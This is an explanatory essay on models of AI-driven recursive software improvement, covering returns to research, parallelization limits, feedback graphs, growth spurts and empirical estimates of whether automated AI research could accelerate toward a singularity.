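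This is a good argument against someone who believes both that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would gain little, but not against someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland concede that this second view would imply limited acceleration. The tenfold figure is based on a hunch about a hypothetical company.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

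An exponent measured on thousands of researchers may not hold for millions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce could do the most easily divided tasks first, so additional researchers would become less and less useful. Greenblatt and Lifland's reduction of the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 has a similar effect. But as long as the exponent stays at or above some fixed positive value, a large enough workforce can still reach any speed.

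Trammell (2026) rejects that implication in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article summarising his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. A company that doubles all the inputs to a factory can at least double its output by building a second factory, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because having the same blueprint twice is no better than having it once. Additional researchers help only if the work can be divided into different useful tasks, done simultaneously and recombined.

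Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. The standard equation allows such a rapid doubling, since with λ at 0.5, a trillion times as many engineers would make progress a million times as fast.

He therefore adds a second quantity, parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining research. Examples are an accurate simulator of a factory's production line, or Anthropic's "agent teams", which let many AI agents work on one project. Effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. At any moment a field can use only a finite number of researchers, but better technology can raise that number.

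In Jones's notation, suppose this maximum grows in proportion to A^q, while the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. If q is one or more, the maximum keeps up and the standard result survives. If q is below one, the maximum eventually limits research, and the feedback exponent falls to 1 + λq − β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4:

- at a q of 0.9 there is still a singularity, but from any given growth rate it takes twice as long to arrive as in the standard model;
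- at 0.8 growth is exponential;
- below 0.8 it fades.

The threshold is 1/r, the same as Tadepalli derives for η, because in both cases useful labour does not grow in proportion to software.

History provides little evidence about q. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so past data come mostly from periods when the maximum did not matter. An automated workforce could outgrow that maximum much faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, such a workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

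AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers that can usefully work together. But today's copies think too much alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make the copies more diverse than a human team. Better individual judgement would also speed up research, even if the number of copies stayed the same.

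Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasting one, and especially its date, from historical returns alone. His model also rules out acceleration if those returns are too low, but if they are high enough, the outcome also depends on q. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to make the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that maximum rises. The argument that some maximum exists is hard to dispute, but without such experiments nobody knows whether it is closer to ten thousand researchers or ten billion.

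### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

A project does not move from human to automated research in one step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the transition in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, the speed at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power, the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, restates this as an equation. If T is the effort of the human team, I the intelligence of its AI and R the recalcitrance, and the AI's effort simply adds to the team's, then

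dI/dt = (T + I)/R

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI starts to contribute more than the people do. In this equation, the crossover occurs when I equals T.

With constant recalcitrance, the sum T + I grows exponentially. If the AI starts with almost no ability, the crossover comes when the sum has doubled, so the size of the team does not affect the date. A team ten times as large improves its AI ten times as fast, but that AI must overtake ten times as much human effort. The larger project ends up with an AI ten times as intelligent and keeps that lead, which is another level effect.

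The crossover doesn't start an acceleration in this case either. The AI's percentage growth rate is highest early on, when people do most of the work and the system is still small. It falls to 2/R at the crossover and then towards 1/R.

The growth rate rises only if recalcitrance, R, falls as the AI improves. If R is k/I, the growth rate is (T + I)/k, where T is the human contribution, I is the AI's and k is a constant. This rate is nearly constant while people do most of the work, has doubled by the time the AI contributes as much as they do, and then rises towards a singularity. If R instead rises in proportion to I, the AI eventually improves by the same absolute amount each year.

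Constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's terms corresponds to a β of one in Jones's model, not zero as one might assume, because recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β−1) when λ is one. Each additional unit of A then takes the same effort, so each additional per cent takes more effort as A grows. Hoffman doubts Bostrom's suggestion that Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, is an example of falling recalcitrance, because the industry was also putting increasing resources into designing and making chips.

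### Dividing effort between hardware and software

Hoffman's own model drops the assumption that a project's AI works only on improving itself. It can also earn money to buy hardware. If H is the project's hardware and S its software, intelligence is

I = S^α H^β

where β is the return to hardware, not the difficulty exponent of Jones's equation. A share x of the AI's effort goes into software and the rest into earning money for hardware, and both stocks grow in proportion to the effort spent on them.

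Let Q be all the effort the AI has made so far. If it has always used the same split, S is proportional to xQ and H to (1 − x)Q, so I is proportional to

x^α (1 − x)^β Q^(α+β)

This is largest when α/x equals β/(1 − x), which gives

x = α/(α + β)

If software and hardware have equal exponents, the project should divide its effort equally between them, whatever the price of hardware. A project that can also borrow to buy hardware would have more of its AI's effort left for software.

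Since Q increases at the rate I, its growth follows dQ/dt = KQ^(α+β) for some constant K. This is the feedback equation with α + β in place of p, so progress fades, stays exponential or reaches a singularity depending on whether the sum is below, equal to or above one. The split is the same for any measure of intelligence that rises with S^α H^β, but the growth regimes depend on the measure. In Hoffman's first example, intelligence is the logarithm of the product SH, so there is no singularity even though both exponents are one.

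Hoffman's conclusion that the best split stays the same even if hardware becomes exponentially cheaper is only approximately true. To keep hardware and software in balance as prices fall, a project has to add hardware faster than software, which takes more than the usual share of effort unless the project is growing much faster than prices are falling.

Hoffman wanted to know whether one project could leave all others behind by improving itself in secret. In the model, this depends on α + β. Suppose one project starts with ten times as much hardware and software as another. If both exponents are 0.5, the two grow at the same percentage rate and the larger one stays ten times ahead. If both are 0.6, the larger project initially grows at 1.6 times the smaller one's percentage rate, and its lead widens. If both are 0.4, it initially grows at 0.63 times the smaller one's rate, and the smaller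 project gradually closes the gap.

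## How can several feedback loops be combined in one graph?

Hoffman's model combines all of a project's feedback into one exponent, α + β. But better software can speed up research by several routes, which may differ greatly in strength. Cunningham and colleagues represent these routes as a directed graph, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow, or edge, runs from an input to something it helps produce. Each edge is labelled with the elasticity between the two. For example, an edge of 0.5 from AI capability to new improvements means that systems 1 per cent more capable produce improvements 0.5 per cent faster.

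Feedback takes the form of paths that start at software quality, A, and end at its own rate of change, dA/dt. Two rules turn these paths into a single number:

- The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it.
- The total strength is the sum over all paths from A to dA/dt.

For small percentage changes, effects multiply along a path and add up across separate paths. If 1 per cent more A makes AI systems 1.2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent, then 1 per cent more A speeds up improvement by 0.6 per cent through that path. Progress accelerates when the total across all paths is above one.

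If all the elasticities are constant, the total equals the feedback exponent p, which has the same threshold. The graph method differs from the models that start with a power law mainly because it does not require constant elasticities.

### From one loop to two

Jones's model has the smallest graph. Two edges lead into dA/dt, one from research labour with elasticity λ and one from A with elasticity 1 − β. No edge leads from A to labour, because better software does not create more human researchers, so the only loop is the direct one from A to dA/dt, which Cunningham and colleagues call the self-feedback loop. Its strength, 1 − β, is below one whenever ideas get harder to find.

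The graph then includes AI capability as a node. Better software yields more capable systems from the same training compute, and more capable systems find further improvements faster. The core feedback loop runs from the software level, A, through capability to the rate of software improvement, dA/dt. In the next table, the self-loop is 0.3 in both columns, and only the edge from capability to new improvements changes, from 0.5 to 0.6.

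| Path | Weaker edge | Stronger edge |
|---|---|---|
| A → dA/dt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A → capability → dA/dt | 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.02 |

If the elasticities total 0.9, growth slows, and each doubling of A takes 7 per cent longer than the one before. If they total 1.02, growth accelerates, but each doubling is only 1.4 per cent shorter than the last. If the first doubling took a year and the elasticities never changed, the singularity would arrive about 73 years after that doubling began.

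In the simple case of full automation with fixed compute, AI labour grows in proportion to A. The core loop then has strength λ and the total is 1 − β + λ, so the test reduces to λ > β. In the graph, Tadepalli's parameter η is the elasticity on the edge from A to AI labour.

Adding a node to the graph does not always add a loop. Cunningham and colleagues add nodes for training data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. As long as the supply of each is fixed, no path from A runs through these nodes, so the formula for the total stays the same. A fixed supply can still weaken an existing edge. For example, if AI researchers have to wait to run experiments, making them more capable speeds up discovery less than it otherwise would.

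Two of the paper's authors also call the edge from capability to new improvements the most uncertain relationship in the model, in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that describes the paper's calibration as "very loose". That calibration puts the core loop below the threshold for now. Earlier models had to assume a formula for how people, AI systems and compute combine in research. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write that formula down, but that researchers may still be able to measure the elasticity it would produce.

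### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI systems might become far better at designing algorithms without becoming far better at anything else. To allow for this, Cunningham and colleagues split capability into two nodes. Narrow capability is the ability to find algorithmic improvements, and an edge leads from it back to dA/dt. Better software also raises broad capability, the ability to produce economic output, but no edge leads back from that node, so it doesn't affect the test for acceleration. Software could therefore improve ever faster while the economy barely changed.

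Whether broad capability accelerates as well depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which it rises when A rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of A multiplied by this pass-through. The superelasticity is the percentage change in the pass-through itself when A rises by 1 per cent, and broad capability accelerates when

total strength of the loops + superelasticity > 1

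Close to the threshold, a small negative superelasticity is enough to make broad capability growth slow down while software growth accelerates. With the example's total of 1.02 and a superelasticity of −0.05, each doubling of A raises A's growth rate by 1.4 per cent but cuts the pass-through by 3.4 per cent, so the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 2 per cent. When feedback is stronger, the pass-through has to fall faster to offset it. The exponents in Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario give a total of 1.39, so the pass-through would have to shrink by about a quarter with each doubling of A to keep broad capability from accelerating.

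The pass-through could fall if a lack of data held back most practical skills. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might produce superhuman algorithm designers but not superhuman managers or nurses.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is nevertheless that the superelasticity is close to zero when the measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score combined from many benchmarks. Across many orders of magnitude, multiplying training compute by a given factor has raised the ECI by about the same amount each time. The guess assumes that better software raises capability in the same way as more compute, which may be wrong because some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Benchmark scores may also be a poor measure of economically useful skill.

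METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges a similar problem with its own tests. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. This is good evidence that narrow and broad capabilities differ, but not that the superelasticity is negative, because performance on messy work could be lower and still rise at the same percentage rate. Estimating the superelasticity would require tracking performance on both kinds of work over several generations of models.

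The split between narrow and broad capability is also less clear in practice than in theory. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. A system built to do well on benchmarks might also discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would quickly raise broad capability too. But such systems could equally keep finding small, measurable gains and miss the major breakthroughs, in which case the lack of broad capability would eventually weaken the narrow loop as well.

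### Growth spurts

Training an AI system involves many algorithms, and AI will probably improve some of them much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that are both necessary, whose compute costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI helps improve only A₂. Suppose each process initially uses 50 units of compute. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for the second process to zero, the first process, training, still uses 50 of the original 100 units. Unlimited progress on A₂ therefore only doubles the overall efficiency A. Amdahl's law sets the same limit on a job that can be only partly divided among workers.

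The edge from A₂ to A weakens here. Its elasticity equals the share of the remaining compute that A₂'s process uses, so it starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as that process needs less compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends because progress has run ahead in one place and stalled in another.

A spurt can end early even if AI can improve nearly everything. The next example uses invented elasticities, but its results follow from the formula. A₂'s process initially accounts for 95 per cent of the compute. The self-loop of A₂ is 0.3, and the product of the edges from A through capability to new improvements is 1.2. If A₂ made up all of A, the total would be 1.5 and progress would accelerate without end.

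| Rise in A since the start | A₂'s share of remaining compute | Growth rate of A relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 |
| 2-fold | 90% | 1.3 |
| 4.5-fold | 77% | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 50% | 1.1 |
| 15-fold | 25% | 0.4 |
| 19-fold | 5% | 0.03 |

The growth rate peaks when A has risen 4.5-fold, well below A's 20-fold limit. At that point more than three quarters of the remaining compute still goes to the process that AI can improve. The table holds A₁ fixed, but in practice people would keep improving it, and their incentive to do so would grow as it accounted for a larger share of the compute.

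An algorithm can also have its own limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum performance, improving the code can at most double that performance.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with new model architectures, because a design that works in a small test can fail in a large, expensive training run.

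In one experiment, returns fell quickly even though results were easy to check. METR (2026) asked AI agents to shorten the training time of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to cut the time by each further 1 per cent. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress soon slowed. Beyond a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model, human researchers would have achieved more for the same money.

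The agents presumably exhausted the kinds of improvement they could find. If so, running more copies of them would add little, and the edge from the amount of AI labour to new improvements would weaken fast. The edge from AI capability to new improvements could still be strong. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement once METR retested their results, but the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the experiment omitted newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. METR also ran the agents alone, so its results do not show how much they could help a human researcher.

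### What happens to a small lead

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes a version of the threshold from stability theory, the study of whether small disturbances grow or die out. Burtsev considers an AI company whose capability is slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, perhaps because someone had a good idea a month early. The company's path is locally stable if this lead shrinks in percentage terms as research continues, and locally unstable if the lead grows, with each gain leading to a larger one. Hoffman's larger project, which pulled further ahead whenever α + β was above one, is an example of instability.

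The outcome depends on a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Burtsev measures capability by how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. For a 1 per cent gain on that measure:

- a, the recursive gain, is the percentage by which the better AI would speed up research if nothing got in its way;
- χ, the operational closure, is the fraction of that speed-up that survives testing, integration, training and deployment;
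- σ, the frontier hardening, is the percentage by which research slows because the easier improvements have gone.

If A is the measure of capability, χa is the strength of the core loop, σ is one minus the self-loop, and R is χa/σ. In the simple case, R equals λ/β, the returns to research. With a self-loop of 0.3, σ is 0.7. If the potential gain is 1.2 and half of it survives, the core loop is 0.6 and R is 0.86. If 60 per cent survives, the core loop is 0.72 and R is 1.03. These two cases match the graph totals of 0.9 and 1.02.

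The closure term, χ, helps separate policies that change the pace of progress from those that can change whether the loop is stable. In the basic model, as in the power-law equation, more money, researchers or compute change only the pace, so a cap on research spending would slow an unstable process without making it stable. Limiting how much AI-generated research goes into successor systems would lower χ and could bring R back below one.

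Human review lowers χ if the reviewers can't keep up, but Burtsev notes that χ can be high even with many people involved, as long as they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently. In practice the two kinds of policy overlap. For example, extra compute raises χ if a shortage of experiments was holding back good ideas. A policy that slows the pace without changing χ is still useful, because it gives people more time to respond.

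Burtsev also models how a loop might weaken. Each research paradigm has a frontier, and σ rises without limit as capability approaches it, so R must eventually fall below one. The scenarios below differ only in recursive gain. In all of them, χ starts at one half and rises with capability. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 50 per cent of the way to the frontier and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 80 per cent, and sets the pace so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback. The peak values of R follow from the model's formula.

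| Recursive gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The numbers in the table aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour and nobody has measured most of the parameters. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes near one, yet ASI arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R exceeds one only between about 11 and 30 per cent of the way to the frontier, well before AGI. A slightly smaller gain that kept R just below one throughout would produce almost the same dates. If the frontier is finite, crossing the threshold no longer determines whether progress fades or becomes a singularity, and the strength of the feedback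 over the whole route matters more than whether R exceeds one.

Feedback can also pass between companies that copy each other's advances. Suppose two similar laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7 and each gains another 0.4 from the other's progress. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Burtsev compares three imagined research networks, in which AGI and ASI arrive when the first member reaches them:

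- Secretive laboratories with strong internal loops take 10.4 years to reach AGI and another 6.1 to reach ASI.
- An open network with 20 per cent less research effort takes 9.8 years and then only 2.8.
- Competing international blocs with 20 per cent more effort reach AGI soonest, in 9.0 years, but need another 4.5 for ASI.

The networks also differ in how long an advance takes to feed back into research, so the results don't isolate the effect of openness. But they illustrate how sharing could matter more than spending, even if no single company's loop is strong enough to accelerate.

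### The limits of local elasticities

Each elasticity in the graph measures the effect of a small change from the present state. A total above one means only that the growth rate of A would rise if A were slightly higher, so even a temporary growth spurt passes this test until it is nearly over. A loop that fails the test today can also pass later if AI takes over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

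Even a total that stays above one forever does not guarantee a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example

dA/dt = A log A

With natural logarithms, the total strength of feedback in this equation is 1 + 1/log A. It is about 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million, and it always stays above one. The growth rate therefore rises forever, yet A is finite at every date because it grows as an exponential of an exponential. A singularity requires the total time A takes to pass through all levels to be finite. That time depends on dA/dt at every level, so elasticities measured at one level cannot determine whether a singularity occurs.

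Like the exponent p, the total does not measure speed. To predict a date, a modeller also needs to know the current growth rate and how every important elasticity will change.

The sum-of-products rule works only when A alone builds up over time. If AI's earnings also pay for a growing stock of chips or data, a matrix of elasticities has to replace the single total.

Cunningham and colleagues list many edges that might weaken. Data, training compute, experiments or the compute for running AI researchers could become scarce, and AI's research skills could prove too specialised. The METR note's two authors do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

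## How large are the measured returns to AI research?

In the simplest model, with research fully automated and compute fixed, progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above one. Because nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, economists estimate r from the work of human researchers and assume that AI researchers would face the same returns.

### Two ways to estimate r

If E stands for research effort, Jones's law gives the growth rate of software quality as

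g_A = δE^λ A^(−β)

One way to estimate r is to find the values of λ and β that best fit this equation to a history of E and A. The equation has three unknowns, so the fit needs at least four measurements of A, and more if chance also affects A. The growth rate of effort must also have varied, because otherwise the fit cannot separate the effects of λ and β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses 67 yearly figures for the United States economy, but research effort and productivity rose so nearly in step that the figures are worth only about three observations for separating the two exponents.

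The other way needs only two growth rates. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time shows how fast the growth rate itself changes:

growth rate of g_A = λg_E − βg_A

Here g_E is the growth rate of research effort. If g_A is roughly constant, the left side is zero and

r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

A field whose software doubles every 9 months while its research effort doubles every 13 months therefore has an r of about 1.4. This ratio of growth rates overstates r if progress was slowing over the period, because λg_E was then smaller than βg_A, and understates r if progress was speeding up.

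### Low returns in the wider economy

The usual baseline comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom and colleagues measured returns to research across several industries and the economy as a whole. For total factor productivity in the United States, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, they estimated β at about 3.1, assuming λ is one, which makes r about 0.32. Dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives a similar figure of 0.27, since productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent. If automated AI research had the same β and λ, each doubling of software would take more than four times as long as the one before.

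The baseline is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to the same data, they got an r of about 0.25 but could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean research effort had no effect on productivity. Bloom and colleagues had measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men, which may be a poor measure of the research that raises productivity. Accepting the low value of r therefore requires other grounds for trusting this measure of effort.

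Returns also differ greatly between fields. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high. Because estimates range from 0.3 to 7, the economy-wide average is weak evidence about returns in AI software.

### Chess and four other kinds of software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into compute savings, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, and obtained 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that a shared testing platform completed each day. The fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard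 error 0.15). This r is just over one standard error below one, which is weak evidence of fading progress.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing these rates gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, because the pace of progress was not constant. According to the fitted exponents, extra testing raised the growth rate of efficiency by about 9 per cent a year while increasing difficulty lowered it by about 26 per cent, so progress slowed by about 17 per cent a year.

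The chess estimate measures labour by the number of tests run, which depends on the computers available as well as on the number of people proposing changes. It may therefore reflect returns to experiments more than returns to researchers. Contributors may also have run more tests when improvements seemed within reach, which would bias the estimate in an unknown direction.

For most software, the only available figure is an average growth rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four such fields using Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data. Before they used any data, their 90 per cent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37. They then updated it on a single observation per field, measuring effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. The table's doubling times for the number of authors follow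 from their reported growth-rate ratios.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

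Only the top two fields are part of machine learning. SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the probability lies above one. These probabilities assume that the equation is right and that the number of authors measures effort, and one data point per field is not enough to test either assumption.

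Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls an r above one very plausible but gives most weight to chess, and finds no strong evidence that software alone could produce a singularity. It describes the results for the other four fields as statistically insignificant, although the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. That interval deserves little trust, because it relies on a two-year doubling time inferred from the usual two-year figure for Moore's law and a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

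### From computer vision to language models

In 2025 Forethought started from the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision and argued that the true value for AI was probably higher. The estimate omits post-training enhancements, meaning fine-tuning, prompting and the extra software that lets a model use tools. A single enhancement often improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Counting these enhancements, along with methods that make models run faster, could as much as double r. New capabilities not reflected in efficiency figures could plausibly double it again. Forethought's best guess was that r is between about 1 and 4.

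The upper end of that range rests mostly on judgement. One supporting calculation uses algorithms in general, dividing their median efficiency improvement of 28 per cent a year by the roughly 7 per cent annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States. The ratio is 4, but Forethought advises treating it with particular caution. The adjustment for post-training also raises only the output side of the ratio. If the count of researchers left out the people who developed these techniques, they must be added to the input side, and r rises by less.

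Later that year, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the Bayesian method again and added language models. Its central estimates for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, the only one wholly above one. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still used these three estimates to argue that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

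The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a method, a publication database and, for computer vision and reinforcement learning, much the same efficiency figures. An error in any of these would affect all the studies that use it.

### How much of the progress came from compute?

The estimates based on author counts are probably too high if hardware is fixed, because compute for experiments was growing along with the number of authors. Some of the measured gains may also appear only in large training runs, which growing budgets made possible.

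Ho and Whitfill's second calculation, which measures effort at OpenAI alone from late 2022 to 2025, shows how large this bias could be. OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous yearly rate of 0.85 (a factor of 2.3 a year), its spending on compute at 1.3 (a factor of 3.7), and the training efficiency of language models at 1.1 (a factor of 3).

To combine staff and compute, Ho and Whitfill need the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. In a competitive market, this should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a share of 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, adding their equity and including a broader set of research costs raises the share to about 75 per cent. The average is 0.67, so research effort grew at

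0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Crediting all the progress to staff would have given 1.1/0.85, or about 1.29. The same record therefore puts r above or below one depending on whether compute counts as an input.

Even OpenAI's estimate of 0.96 is too high if compute stops growing. With an elasticity of 0.67 for compute, doubling labour alone raises research effort as much as increasing both labour and compute by about a quarter. The value to compare with one is then 0.33 times r, which is 0.32 for OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to their other estimates, and all fall below one. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

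Forethought makes a smaller correction for the same problem, halving its range to between 0.5 and 2. It expects better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that fixed hardware can run more of them, and it expects AI researchers to learn more from each one. The halving is a rough judgement. Ho and Whitfill's larger cut comes from a formula that assumes the elasticity would stay at 0.67 if AI labour became abundant and compute did not. OpenAI's spending shares cannot confirm that assumption, because they come from a period when both inputs were growing fast.

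### How fast is AI software improving?

Estimates of the growth rate of efficiency, the numerator of r, range from about threefold to tenfold a year. The next table divides each estimate by OpenAI's growth in research effort, 1.15, and the last column applies the correction for fixed compute.

| Measure of software progress | Doubling time | Gain per year | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
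| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Ho and Whitfill's figure | 7.6 months | 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Forethought's compromise | 6 months | 4 times | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Chan and colleagues' figure | 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 1.60 | 0.53 |
| Cost of running language models | 3.6 months | 10 times | 2.0 | 0.66 |

Depending on which of these figures is used, r ranges from below one to twice that. None of them raises the last column to one, which would require more than a thirtyfold improvement every year. On these numbers, the treatment of compute matters more than the exact pace of software progress.

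The rows also measure different things. The bottom row is based on the falling price of running a model of given ability, which reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins as well as better software. Forethought therefore thinks it overstates the pace of software progress. It thinks the eight-month figure understates that pace because it omits post-training, so it uses a figure in between, about six months. The eight-month figure has a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to values of r between 1.4 and 0.5.

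Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, though they consider the evidence for this quite weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. If so, that assumption fails and the ratio of growth rates understates r. But AI systems now do part of the research, and counts of human staff omit their work. Research effort has therefore grown faster than the figures show, which makes r look too high. Because these errors run in opposite directions, faster recent progress doesn't necessarily mean a higher r.

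Even within one field, the way efficiency is measured can change whether the estimate of r is above or below 1. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The nine-month figure that Erdil and colleagues used comes from a statistical model of how performance depends on resources, and covers 2012 to 2022. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months, OpenAI's figure gives an r of about 0.8, while the nine-month figure gives 1.4.

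Other measurements show faster progress but cover shorter periods. OpenAI found doubling times of four to six months for language translation, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. Progress is also very uneven across algorithms, which a single growth rate for "software" averages over. In a broad survey, nearly half of the algorithm classes showed almost no improvement over several decades when applied to large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

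### Who counts as a researcher?

The number of authors in a field is a poor proxy for research labour because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. The technique owes much to computer vision researchers, whom a count of natural language processing authors leaves out. OpenAI's staff numbers also undercount research labour, since the company draws on academic research.

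Leaving people out of the count biases r only if their number grew at a different rate from the number of people counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so a broader measure would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. For example, if the true effort behind computer vision doubled every 18 months instead of every 13, r would be 2 instead of 1.4. The correction may be smaller than that, because ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful if nobody has tested them in very large training runs.

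Changes in the quality of researchers also affect estimates of r. A fast-growing field may attract people who are less productive on average than its pioneers. The number of authors then overstates the growth in research effort, and the estimate of r is too low. If newcomers are better than their predecessors, the estimate is too high. Chan and colleagues conclude that imperfect proxies for labour could bias r in either direction.

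### Training costs and running costs

The estimates for computer vision and language models measure training efficiency rather than the running costs of an automated workforce. The reinforcement learning estimate is even further removed from those costs, because it measures how little experience a system needs to learn. How much these mismatches matter depends on how closely the different kinds of efficiency move together.

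Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run image recognition systems halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, close to the 16-month halving time for training. For language models, the cost of running a system of a given ability seems to have fallen faster than the cost of training one. Chan and colleagues cite price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, and attribute a substantial fraction of these falls to software. This suggests that an r based on running costs could be higher than the published values. However, prices fell fastest for particular tasks, and research requires many skills at once.

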